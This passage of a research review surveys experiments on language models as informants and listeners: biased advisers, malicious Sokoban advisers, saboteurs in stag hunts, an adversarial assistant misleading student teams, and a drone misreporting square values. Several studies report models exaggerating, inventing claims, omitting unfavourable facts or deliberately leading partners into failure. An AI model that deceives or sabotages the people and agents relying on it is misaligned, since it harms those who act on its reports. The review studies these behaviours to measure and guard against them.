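A group can fail in an informant game because of bad advice, poor listening or poor coordination, and its success rate does not show which. Suppose all five receivers must reach the good site. If 30% of reports are true and all five receivers follow every report, the group succeeds 30% of the time. The success rate is also 30% if every report is true but the receivers, who run on the same model and always decide alike, follow 30% of them. If every report is true and each receiver independently follows 79% of them, the group succeeds about 31% of the time. The remedy differs in each case, because receivers who follow false reports need to be more cautious, those who reject true reports need to be more trusting, and those who fail to coordinate need a way to agree.

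A designer can separate these faults by testing each role alone. As informant, a language model sends messages to a receiver whose rule the designer has fixed. As listener, it receives messages whose accuracy the designer controls, and its payoff does not depend on any other receiver. If the model does well in both roles but a group of its copies still fails, the cause is probably coordination.

### An informant that wants the listener to overshoot

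Crawford and Sobel's game is well suited to testing a language model as informant, because the theory gives an exact figure for how much a biased informant can credibly reveal. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the informant. Each model was shown a number between 0 and 1 and told that the receiver wanted to choose exactly that number, but that its own payoff was highest if the receiver chose a slightly higher one. On the one-kilometre road of the earlier example, the informant would want the receiver to stop 10, 40, 80 or 120 metres beyond the good spot.

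The benchmark is the most informative equilibrium, in which the informant names one of several stretches of road. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored informativeness by dividing the road into 20 equal parts and measuring how much of the uncertainty about the right part a message removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Bias on a one-kilometre road | Most categories possible | Benchmark informativeness | Models' informativeness |
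|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 40 metres | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 80 metres | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 120 metres | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages cover GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. They exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The models revealed less as their interests moved away from the receiver's, but they always revealed far more than the theory allows. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

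In most messages, the model added its bias to the true number and announced the total. When the bias was 10 metres, 99.5% of reports were within 2 metres of that total. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to find the exact spot, so these messages were false but hid almost nothing from that receiver. A test of an informant should therefore record both whether each statement is true and how much a listener could learn from it.

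The models behaved as if the receiver would believe every number. But the receiver was a statistical program that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to the messages afterwards, and it learned to subtract the bias.

An informant does not benefit from being vague with such a receiver. With a bias of 120 metres, an informant who reveals everything loses only because the receiver stops 120 metres short of where the informant would like. If the informant says only "near" or "far", the average shortfall is the same, but the receiver also makes errors within each stretch, so the informant's expected loss is more than three times as large. The models' openness is therefore poor evidence that they would give up a deception that benefited them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues recognise this and say they would next run an experiment in which vagueness benefits the informant.

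They also tested whether the models could have played the equilibrium. When told how many categories the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct category in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models that do not reason before answering almost never did. A model that named a correct category did not necessarily calculate it, because the formula is standard and was probably in the training data. As a check, the researchers also told the models that there were more categories than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a category from the correct division in 9% to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. The hint made the informant worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, as the loss calculation would suggest.

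An error in parsing the messages nearly reversed this experiment's conclusion about the reasoning models. The original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as the number 0.51, then treated both as points on the same scale. GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-part division in 80% of its messages for the smallest bias, but the program reported only two categories. The researchers found the error by scoring the text of the messages directly.

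### When the listener can check some of the claims

Many advisers mix facts that a listener can check with opinions that nobody can check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game built around this mixture, and tests the same five models as informants and as listeners.

In one version, an agent represents a job applicant with 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. The agent chooses which attributes to describe and pays a small fee for each claim. A recruiter's agent reads the message, pays to check a few claims, and then estimates every attribute. The recruiter earns more for accurate estimates. The applicant's agent gains from accurate estimates of some attributes and inflated estimates of others, and it pays a penalty if a check exposes a false claim. The other versions set the same game in an insurance claim and a used-car listing.

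These are the results with 12 attributes:

| Model | Payoff as informant | Payoff as listener | Listener's accuracy | Cost of listener's checks | True claims rejected, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
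| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.05 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that do well in one role mostly do poorly in the other. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini ranked last in both roles once the researchers combined the smaller and larger versions. The correlation between the combined ratings for the two roles is −0.92 without GPT-4.1 mini and 0.06 with it. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

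The listener's payoff is also a poor measure of gullibility here. It is almost exactly accuracy minus the cost of checking, and accuracy hardly varied between the models. GPT-4.1 mini judged applicants about as well as the others but spent more than twice as much on checks. GPT-5-mini had the highest payoff because it spent little on checks, even though it rejected the most true claims. A designer who looked only at the final column would have thought GPT-5-mini the most distrustful listener and GPT-4.1 mini the least, even though GPT-4.1 mini relied on checks more heavily than any other model.

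One prompt made Grok a better listener, which supports this reading. In it, Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the best listener in each earlier round had checked each kind of claim, and capped its spending. With 24 attributes, Grok's payoff rose by 6.5%, mainly because it spent 18.7% less on checks.

An informant's low payoff could be a sign of honesty. GPT-4.1 mini made almost no false claims about checkable or uncheckable attributes, though it left many attributes out. Kimi and Grok stated most attributes in the smaller version and exaggerated many of them. Gemini left out attributes carrying about half the total weight and offered little justification for its claims, which made listeners more sceptical.

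The rules also changed how one informant deceived. Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok as the informant and GPT-5-mini as the listener. When claims were free and nobody could check them, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the listener automatically learned the truth about every attribute Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones. The listener judged most accurately under automatic checking and least accurately when it could check nothing, even though it was more suspicious then. An informant's rate of false claims therefore depends on both the model and the rules, and a designer who adds a way to check advice should expect more omissions.

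### A listener that could solve the problem alone

Basta and colleagues distinguish two ways a listener can judge a message. Vigilance towards the source means asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and vigilance towards the content means asking whether the message fits what the listener already knows. Many tests of language models allow both, but receivers in the five-receiver game have no evidence about the site, so only vigilance towards the source can help them.

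*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes across a grid onto goal squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One language model played while another advised it in ordinary language. A planning program gave the adviser the correct solution, so its influence did not depend on its own skill at the puzzle. A benevolent adviser tried to help the player, and a malicious one tried to make the player waste moves or reach an unsolvable position.

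Players were normally told only that the advice might or might not be useful. In a third condition, the adviser was malicious, and the player was told that the adviser might be trying to cause a bad outcome. The experiment used ten puzzles and every pairing of five models.

Their vigilance score counts the cases where a player follows good advice or resists bad advice, subtracts the cases where it does the reverse, and divides by the number of cases where advice could have made a difference. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a player that always follows or always resists advice does not score well.

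| Model | Solved alone | Made others fail when malicious | Vigilance without warning | Vigilance with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 55% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 61% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 59% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 43% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The column for making others fail counts only puzzles that the player could solve alone. Grok 4 Fast was nearly perfect without help, yet malicious advisers misled it more easily than any other model. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone and still solved 88% of them with a malicious adviser. Robinson and colleagues found no reliable relation between solving skill and either persuasiveness or vigilance, though with five models they could have detected only a strong one. GPT-5 was both the best malicious adviser and the most vigilant player, which counts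 against a general trade-off between the two roles.

Warning the models that the adviser might be malicious helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most. Its success rate was then statistically indistinguishable from its rate without advice. Grok improved but still failed many puzzles that it could have solved by ignoring the adviser. DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed.

No player received the warning while it had a benevolent adviser, so the experiment cannot show how much good advice a warned player would refuse. The warning may make a player refuse more of it, as a similar warning did with GPT-6 Luna in Basta and colleagues' test.

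Players generally produced less reasoning text with benevolent advice than alone. With malicious advice, they produced more when they resisted it and less when they failed a puzzle they could solve alone. This suggests that the misled players often adopted the adviser's plan without working through it. Some of the difference could also arise because a game that reaches a dead end early may be shorter.

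Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave correct hints when it was told to mislead players as their adviser, while GPT-5 consistently tried to lead them into dead ends. If a designer used Claude Sonnet 4 as the saboteur in an informant game, the receivers could look perceptive only because some of its advice was correct. The designer could detect this problem by first testing whether the model misleads when told to.

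### Judging advice by what the speaker stands to gain

For an informant game, the more relevant skill is using the speaker's motive to decide how much to believe the advice when the advice itself offers no clue. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in three experiments.

In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy picture. Each model then saw another player's number and could revise its own. Sometimes the number was advice meant to influence the model, and sometimes the model had secretly seen the other player's actual answer. Both models moved less towards advice than towards a secretly observed answer, as people do. They also moved less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating.

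Asking the models to reason in writing made them follow the other player more in every condition. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people moved about a third of the way.

The second experiment compared the models with a rational listener. In this account, a speaker cares partly about the listener's reward, *R*<sub>L</sub>, and partly about its own, *R*<sub>S</sub>. The weight *λ* measures its benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism, and it values the listener's choice at

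*λR*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*R*<sub>S</sub>

Suppose a product would cost the listener $100 and earn the speaker a $50 commission. A friend with *λ* = 0.8 values the sale at 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −70 and would tend not to recommend it. A stranger with *λ* = 0.2 values it at +20 and would tend to recommend it. A rational listener therefore treats the friend's recommendation as better evidence that the product is good. If the commission were $1,000, even the friend would value the sale at +120, and the friend's recommendation would be much weaker evidence.

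The models read recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four people, ranging from a stranger to a romantic partner, who stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Wu and colleagues asked each model separately how trustworthy the person was, how attractive the payment was, and how good the recommended option seemed. They then calculated what a rational listener with the same views about trust and payment would conclude. These are the average correlations between that conclusion and the model's own:

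| Group | Models and correlations |
|---|---|
| Large models without built-in reasoning | GPT-4o 0.91, Llama 3.3 70B 0.88, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.85, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.79 |
| Reasoning models | o3-mini 0.72, o1 0.71, DeepSeek-R1 0.33 |
| Small models | Llama 3.1 8B 0.61, Llama 3.2 3B 0.35, Gemma 3 4B 0.29 |

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the reasoning models' poor results may apply only to the first generation of such models. GPT-5, a later reasoning model, was the most vigilant player in the Sokoban study.

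DeepSeek-R1's average obscures a large difference between two roles. Its correlation with the rational listener was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. A designer who tests a model as a receiver should therefore not assume that it will be as vigilant when it assists a user.

These correlations give some information about a model's sensitivity but little about its readiness to follow an informant. If a model rated every product 20 points too highly, its correlation would not change, but it would buy too many bad products. An informant game with a known trust threshold can measure both sensitivity and readiness to follow.

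For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the channel's trustworthiness, the value of the sponsorship to the channel, and the quality of the product. The correlations with the rational listener were now between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was statistically reliable in eight. The highest correlation was still only 0.31. The fit was generally better for shorter segments, so irrelevant detail may have distracted the models.

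The loss of vigilance between the second and third experiments is probably smaller than the results suggest. The recommendations in the second ranged from unpaid advice by a romantic partner to highly paid advice by a stranger, whereas every speaker in the third, which used YouTube advertisements, was a paid promoter. A narrower range of motives lowers a correlation even if the listener reasons just as well. The rational account also leaves out what the advertisements said about the products, and the listener could have had good reason to base some ratings on that.

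The label given to a source can influence a model as much as the source's motive does. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions about reading passages, general knowledge and morality. The prompt said that some friends, human experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever the label.

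When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the models agreed with them on 37% of the reading questions, 39% of the general-knowledge questions and 64% of the moral questions. When the same wrong answer came from nine language models, the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%. Friends had about as little influence as language models. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, since the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice. The difference in agreement between adviser labels is therefore a cleaner measure of the experts' influence.

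The models also received conflicting answers from one human and one language model. When the human was an expert, the models changed their original answers on only 7% to 13% of questions. When they did change, they sided with the expert 91% of the time on reading questions, 95% on general knowledge and 81% on moral questions. When the human was only a friend, models that changed their answers sided with the friend less than half the time.

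These results do not establish over-trust. The example prompts do not state how often the experts are right, and in ordinary life nine experts who agree are usually worth believing. The models had no information showing that the experimenters had assigned the answers at random. A test that calls its informant an expert should state how often its experts are right, and should include rounds that give the same message without the word "expert".

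### Whether models miss the motive or fail to use it

Two common explanations for why a listener trusts a self-interested speaker are that the listener cannot work out what the speaker wants, and that it works this out but fails to act on it.

The small models in Wu and colleagues' second experiment are the best evidence that some models are unable to take a speaker's motives into account. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B read short, explicit descriptions of who was speaking and what they would earn, yet their conclusions bore little relation to their own ratings of trust and payment. Inability does not explain the results for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which handled those descriptions well and had trouble only with the advertisements. DeepSeek-R1 shows even more clearly that a model does not always use an ability it has, since changing its role from listener to assistant removed the effect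 of motives on its judgement.

The effect of reminders suggests another possibility, that the model can infer the motive but does not try to until something in the prompt raises the question. One sentence about incentives improved the judgements of advertisements, and one warning turned Gemini 2.5 Pro from a poor judge of advisers into a good one, though neither gave the model any new ability.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) is indirectly relevant here. The study used a story in which a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and may report him, and it asked why the doctor acted as he did. Gemma 4 12B rated a doctor who reported the fraud as less selfish and less hostile than human participants did, and four recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, showed the same pattern.

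A low rating could mean that the model suspected malice but avoided mentioning it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained a statistical probe to estimate how strongly the model's internal activity represents a motive. For the selfish and hostile motives, the probe's readings and the model's stated ratings did not reliably differ, so the test found no sign of concealed suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the stated ratings were clearly higher than the probe's readings.

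They then had Gemma complete a sentence about an insurance employee's reasons in a similar story. People had named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in about 9% to 16% of their answers, and Gemma did so in at most 1%. When an added sentence gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%, while an irrelevant sentence of the same length left it at 7% or less. Gemma could infer malice easily but seldom did so unless the story supplied a reason.

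Wu and Shi did not ask whether the accusation was true, so their results do not measure trust. People's ratings can't show which judgments are accurate, since nobody knows the real motive of an invented doctor. But if the same habit affects how models judge informants, a receiver that has been told about possible saboteurs may be much warier than one that must think of them itself. A designer who announces the prior would then miss some of the over-trust that occurs when nobody mentions hidden motives.

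Grok 4 Fast does not fit that explanation as well. It was told that its adviser might be malicious, and it could solve nearly every puzzle alone, but it still followed bad advice. Unless it misunderstood the warning, it failed to act on it. The Sokoban results cannot show which happened, because Robinson and colleagues based their scores on puzzle outcomes, which do not show what the player believed about the adviser.

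An informant game with one listener could separate these explanations. Suppose 30% of informants are honest and the rest are innkeepers who earn a commission whenever someone goes north. The good site is worth 4, home is worth 3, and the listener needs no companions, so the trust threshold is 0.75. As calculated earlier, a recommendation to go north is correct 59% of the time, and a recommendation to go south is always correct. The listener should therefore stay home if told "north" and go south if told "south".

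The designer gives the same history to three separate copies of the model. The first says which recommendation would benefit a dishonest informant, the second estimates the chance that the report is true, and the third chooses where to go. If the first copy cannot identify the commission as a reason to say "north", the model has missed the motive. If it can, but the second copy gives "north" and "south" the same chance of being true, the model has not connected the motive to the message. If the estimates are right but the third copy still goes north, the model has not acted on them. If the third copy stays at home after both recommendations, the model distrusts every informant.

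The copies must be separate because asking a copy about the informant's motives reminds it to consider them. Another copy can get that reminder before it chooses. If it stays at home after "north" and travels after "south", while the copy without the reminder follows the informant both times, the model was able to take motives into account but needed a prompt to do so.

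## What groups do when messages may be false

A language model that judges an informant well when alone may still fail in a group, because it also has to predict what the other listeners will do. In several recent experiments, groups of models or people had to act on messages that could be false. None was a complete informant game, but they suggest how groups react to broken promises, bad advice and missing information.

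### Broken promises in a stag hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran 720 trials of a four-player stag hunt. Each player earned 10 if all four hunted stag. A player who hunted hare always earned 3, and one who hunted stag earned 0 if anyone else hunted hare. Each trial lasted five rounds. In each round, every player saw the full record of earlier rounds, broadcast one word, and then chose stag or hare. The players came from six model families, with a different model in each seat.

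"Byzantine" refers to the computer science problem of reaching agreement when some participants behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Here the Byzantine player was a simple program that, in every round, broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. The other players received no warning about it in their prompts.

A group of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek succeeded in 77% of rounds without a Byzantine player. With one, the group could never succeed because the hunt needed all four players, so the useful evidence is what the honest players chose. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and third, 27% in the fourth and 38% in the fifth. El Mir and colleagues report that 50% kept cooperating, but that average includes the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. The average for the other four rounds was about 38%.

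The models differed sharply in how often they switched to hare for good after the first broken promise. The table shows the number of trials in which each model did so. The four-player column combines three line-ups of models.

| Model | Four players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 of 45 | 17 of 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 5 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
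| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 of 44 | 0 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 13 | 1 of 18 |

Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always stopped hunting stag, while Qwen and Llama usually continued. GPT-4o's and Claude's choices seem to depend more on which other models they play with. GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round in 12 of its 27 four-player trials, so in those trials it was not reacting to a betrayal. In the first line-up, models that switched to hare earned an average of 2.42 per round, and those that kept hunting stag earned 0.45.

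El Mir and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that honest players detected the betrayal within one round. The evidence is stronger for the models that switched. Across all the experiments, Mixtral and Claude mentioned betrayal in about 90% of their reasoning, while Qwen and Llama did so in 16% to 21%. Some of the persistent players may not have thought much about the broken promise.

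### When it makes sense to keep cooperating

With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile if the chance that all three other players will join is at least 30%. A player who keeps hunting stag at lower odds may be trusting the others' promises too much, or she may be accepting a loss now to restore cooperation in later rounds.

Continuing to hunt stag in the second round is easy to defend. The Byzantine player earned 3 by betraying the group, when it could have earned 10 by keeping its word, so a player who thinks about motives might attribute the betrayal to a mistake or to caution. She might also hope to restore cooperation by example. If she expects this hunt to fail, she gives up 3 now for a chance to gain 7 in each of the next three rounds. The attempt is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-seven chance of restoring cooperation for those rounds.

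By the fifth round, the same player has broken all four of its promises. Someone who started with no idea of its reliability might reasonably give its next promise a 1/6 chance of being kept. If the other two players each hunt stag about a third of the time, independently, the chance that all three will join is about 2%. Yet 38% of choices were still stag at that point, which is hard to explain as anything but over-trust. One fifth-round response from Qwen described a player as consistently hunting hare, but then interpreted the group's repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

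Some doubt remains because the prompts did not state how many rounds there would be, so a player in round five may have hoped to rescue a sixth. A designer can remove this doubt by announcing the last round, since players then know there is no later round to rescue.

In a milder version, the Byzantine player always promised to hunt stag but did so only half the time. If the three honest players had all kept hunting stag, each would have earned 5 per round on average, compared with 3 from hunting hare. Hunting stag was worthwhile for each of them only if the other two were each at least 77% likely to do the same. The honest players chose stag 97% of the time in the first round but 48% in the fifth, and they earned 2.37 per round, less than the 3 they would have earned from hare.

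After one broken promise, a player cannot tell whether her partner always cheats or cheats half the time. Switching to hare at once is the right response to a partner who always cheats, but it considerably lowers the group's payoff if the partner cheats half the time. If an experimenter tests only partners who always cheat, the most suspicious models will therefore appear to have the best judgment.

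### Telling players that messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages players could see in games with no Byzantine player. In a "ring", each player saw the messages of two neighbours. In a "star", one central player saw every message and the others saw only the central player's. Only some groups received an explanation of these limits. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

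| Messages each player could see | Players told about visibility | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player's (star) | 0% | 80% |

The limits themselves did little harm, but the groups failed when players knew that some messages were hidden from them. El Mir and colleagues suggest that this knowledge made the players worry about what the unseen players intended.

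However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of explaining the limits, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompts that explained the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players, so a player in the ring who sees two messages may think that only two others need to join. The records of earlier rounds also left out the players it could not see.

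The first row of the table shows that wording mattered even when both groups saw every message. One group succeeded in 70% of rounds and the other in all of them. In the ordinary game, where the prompt gave the number of players but did not mention visibility, groups succeeded in 77%. The wording therefore probably caused some of the gap in the other two rows too, though a fall from 100% to 5% seems too large for the wording to explain unless it interacts with the limits.

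The star resembles an informant game because most players listen to a single source. When El Mir and colleagues put a Byzantine player at the centre, the honest players chose stag 13% of the time, compared with 28% when the Byzantine player was elsewhere. But they had chosen stag only 24% of the time in a star with no Byzantine player, so they were already too wary for one away from the centre to do any visible extra damage.

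### Behavioural and mechanical failure

A group with a dishonest member can fail because its players choose differently, which is a *behavioural* failure, or because the same choices now lead to a worse result, which is a *mechanical* failure. One Byzantine player cut group success from 77% to 0%, but this failure was entirely mechanical, because the hunt could not have succeeded whatever the others did.

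In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) recorded the information needed to separate the two. They tested seven models in stag hunts, each played by copies of a single model. In their main setting, three of the five players had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. The payoffs, as in the five-receiver game, were 4 for a successful hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for hare.

The players took turns announcing an action with a short justification. The simulator inverted the actions of some players, whom Liu and colleagues call corrupted. If a corrupted player chose stag, the simulator changed the choice to hare, had the same model write a justification for hare, and showed the altered message to later players. It also used the altered action to decide whether the hunt had succeeded. The other players did not know this could happen.

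When one player in five was corrupted, the group succeeded 97% of the time, whether Liu and colleagues counted the original choices or the altered ones. When four in five were corrupted, the group succeeded 78% of the time on the original choices and 12% on the altered ones. Of the 85-percentage-point fall on the altered choices, about 19 points came from changes in what the players chose and the rest from the inversion itself.

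Suppose all five players choose stag. If the simulator inverts two of the choices, three stags remain and the hunt succeeds. If it inverts three, only two remain and the hunt fails. With four corrupted players, the group can succeed only if at least two of them choose hare, which the simulator turns into stag. At that level of corruption, willingness to cooperate lowers a group's measured success rate.

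Payoffs show the same gap. With three corrupted players, honest players earned 1.70 on average, but would have earned 3.22 if the simulator had carried out everyone's original choices. With four corrupted players, the figures were 1.44 and 3.03. Honest players would have earned more by hunting hare, which guaranteed them 2. This does not show that they trusted the messages too much, because the altered message always matched the action that counted. A player who believed every report had an accurate picture of the hunt so far, so anyone who hunted stag after a string of "hare" reports was ignoring the messages.

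Honest players responded to the reports they read. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier reports were of stag than when none were. Liu and colleagues also compared the choices with a simple rule, which is to hunt stag if the share of earlier stag reports is high enough to make that worthwhile. With five players and three needed, the cut-off is about 39%, the same as in the one-round calculations. Across all their settings, the rule matched 83% of honest choices, though only 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. This does not show that the models calculate a cut-off, since a player who followed the majority would often make the same choices.

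The experiment has no uncorrupted games with five players, so it does not show whether 97% success with one corrupted player is the best these models can achieve or already a few points lower. The 78% for original choices cannot serve as the baseline, because players made those choices after reading altered messages from others.

The missing baseline also makes it hard to compare the models' resistance to corruption. In the uncorrupted games that Liu and colleagues did run, mostly with two players, Llama earned 3.56 on average and five of the other models earned the maximum of 4. Llama may therefore have done poorly under corruption only because it plays the stag hunt less well.

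The corrupted players also had no motive. Each made a sincere choice, which the simulator then reversed regardless of the circumstances. A listener therefore could not have used what a corrupted player stood to gain to predict when it would mislead. A saboteur would choose when to mislead, as the patient deceivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did.

In informant games too, a group's success can fall for mechanical reasons, without any change in the receivers' behaviour. For example, if five receivers follow every report, replacing an honest informant with a saboteur that always lies cuts their success from 100% to 0%. A designer can measure the mechanical part of the drop by keeping the recorded choices fixed and recalculating the outcome with true reports. Any remaining difference between the games with an honest informant and the games with a saboteur must come from the receivers'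 choices.

### Advice that sounds cooperative

Language models may also be more susceptible to some kinds of false advice than others. *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory* (2025), a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, examines what happens when the story around a game conflicts with explicit advice about how to play it. Advice to cooperate shifted the cooperation rate by up to 34% when the story was competitive, while advice to compete shifted it by at most 2% when the story was cooperative.

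These figures are the largest shifts across several exploratory experiments, so typical effects may be smaller. If the pattern holds, it helps a saboteur in an informant game, because the saboteur lies by inviting the receivers to go somewhere together, and that kind of advice moved the models most. A saboteur that told the receivers to look after themselves might be less successful, at least when the story describes them as a team.

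The advice in these experiments was about how to play, whereas an informant reports a fact. Models may also have followed the advice because it was an instruction. To check whether the asymmetry carries over to factual reports, a designer could have the informant state only which site is good, once in a story about teammates and once in a story about rivals, with the same payoffs in both.

### Human teams with an adversarial assistant

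In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested people with an AI assistant that secretly worked against them. Twenty-five teams of three university students played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the team members chose a difficulty level and answered a question separately. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and each divided a fixed number of influence points among their teammates, themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. At the end of the round, the members saw the correct answer.

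For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the last 15, it mixed right and wrong answers to lower the team's score. The researchers told the students to form an opinion of the assistant but did not tell them it might be hostile.

A bad assistant can lower the team's score. Suppose each member has one point and splits it equally among the three members and the assistant. If two of the three members are right and the assistant is wrong, the team scores 1.5 out of 3. If the members had given the assistant nothing and split their points equally among themselves, the team would have scored 2.

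Musaffar and colleagues tested a stronger and a weaker version of the assistant. Teams scored significantly less per round with the stronger version than in the first ten rounds (*p* < 0.01). They also scored less with the weaker version, but that drop could have been chance (*p* = 0.12). In the abstract of the paper as published in 2026, they nevertheless describe both versions of the assistant as effective.

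No team kept an honest assistant for all 25 rounds, so fatigue or a change in the questions could explain some of the drop. But neither would easily account for the stronger version doing more damage than the weaker one, a difference that was also statistically significant (*p* < 0.05).

The students became warier. With the stronger version, teams gave the assistant's answer steadily fewer points over the rounds. But the teams did not learn to give more points to their best member or fewer to their worst. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people came to distrust the assistant too late, after it had already done significant harm. This is a reasonable reading of the scores, but it does not establish how much trust would have been right. The assistant had been correct in three-quarters of the early rounds, so it deserved some influence when it first turned hostile.

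The points are also an imperfect measure of trust. A member who wants the highest average score should give all her points to whoever she thinks is most likely to be right. If she thinks the assistant is 60% likely to be right and a teammate 55%, she should give the teammate nothing. A member who splits her points may be doing so out of caution or politeness, so the split doesn't measure how likely she thinks each answer is. The payment rule in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment avoided this problem.

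The researchers then gave language models the same job. Each model received a record of who had been right in earlier rounds, everyone's answers in the current round, and the team's chat. The researchers withheld the question because a model might have been able to answer it unaided. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly lower than the human teams over the 25 rounds, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher. All four scored reliably lower once the assistant turned hostile.

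The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the largest drop in performance. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early error may grow as the model reasons, but they also point out that these models had more room to drop because they did best in the honest rounds. The similarity between models and people is less surprising given that access to the chat clearly improved the model's score, and the chat contained the students' own opinions about whom to believe. A fairer comparison would give a model and a person the same record with the conversation removed.

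### Informed members who misreport or withhold

An informed member of a group may mislead the others without wanting the group to fail. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones exploring a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone could see every square's value. The other chose its square first, knowing only what the informed drone told it. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

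The informed drone misreported values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports (56%) were false. It most often reported a square worth 2 as a 1, or a square worth 1 as a 2. In one round, the available squares were worth −1, 0, 1 and 2. The informed drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. Its partner took the square worth 1, and the informed drone took the square worth 2.

The team scored 3 in that round, the maximum. Honest reports would have produced the same total with the shares reversed. The partner earned more by following the false report than the 0.5 it would have averaged by picking a square at random. This informant is closer to the innkeeper than to a saboteur, and counting its false statements would greatly overstate the harm it did. The partner was right to follow the reports even though more than half of them were false.

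Huang and colleagues attribute the misreporting to the drone's mixed incentives and its partner's inability to check the reports. The direction of the errors fits this explanation. But the paper describes no comparison in which the informed drone's only incentive was the team's success, so some of the false reports could be mistakes.

Some models hold back information even when they have nothing to gain. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of one model in a game where each copy needed facts held by others to complete its tasks. Each copy could see who held which fact, ask for it, and share its own facts for free. Every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A program that always asked, shared and submitted promptly completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

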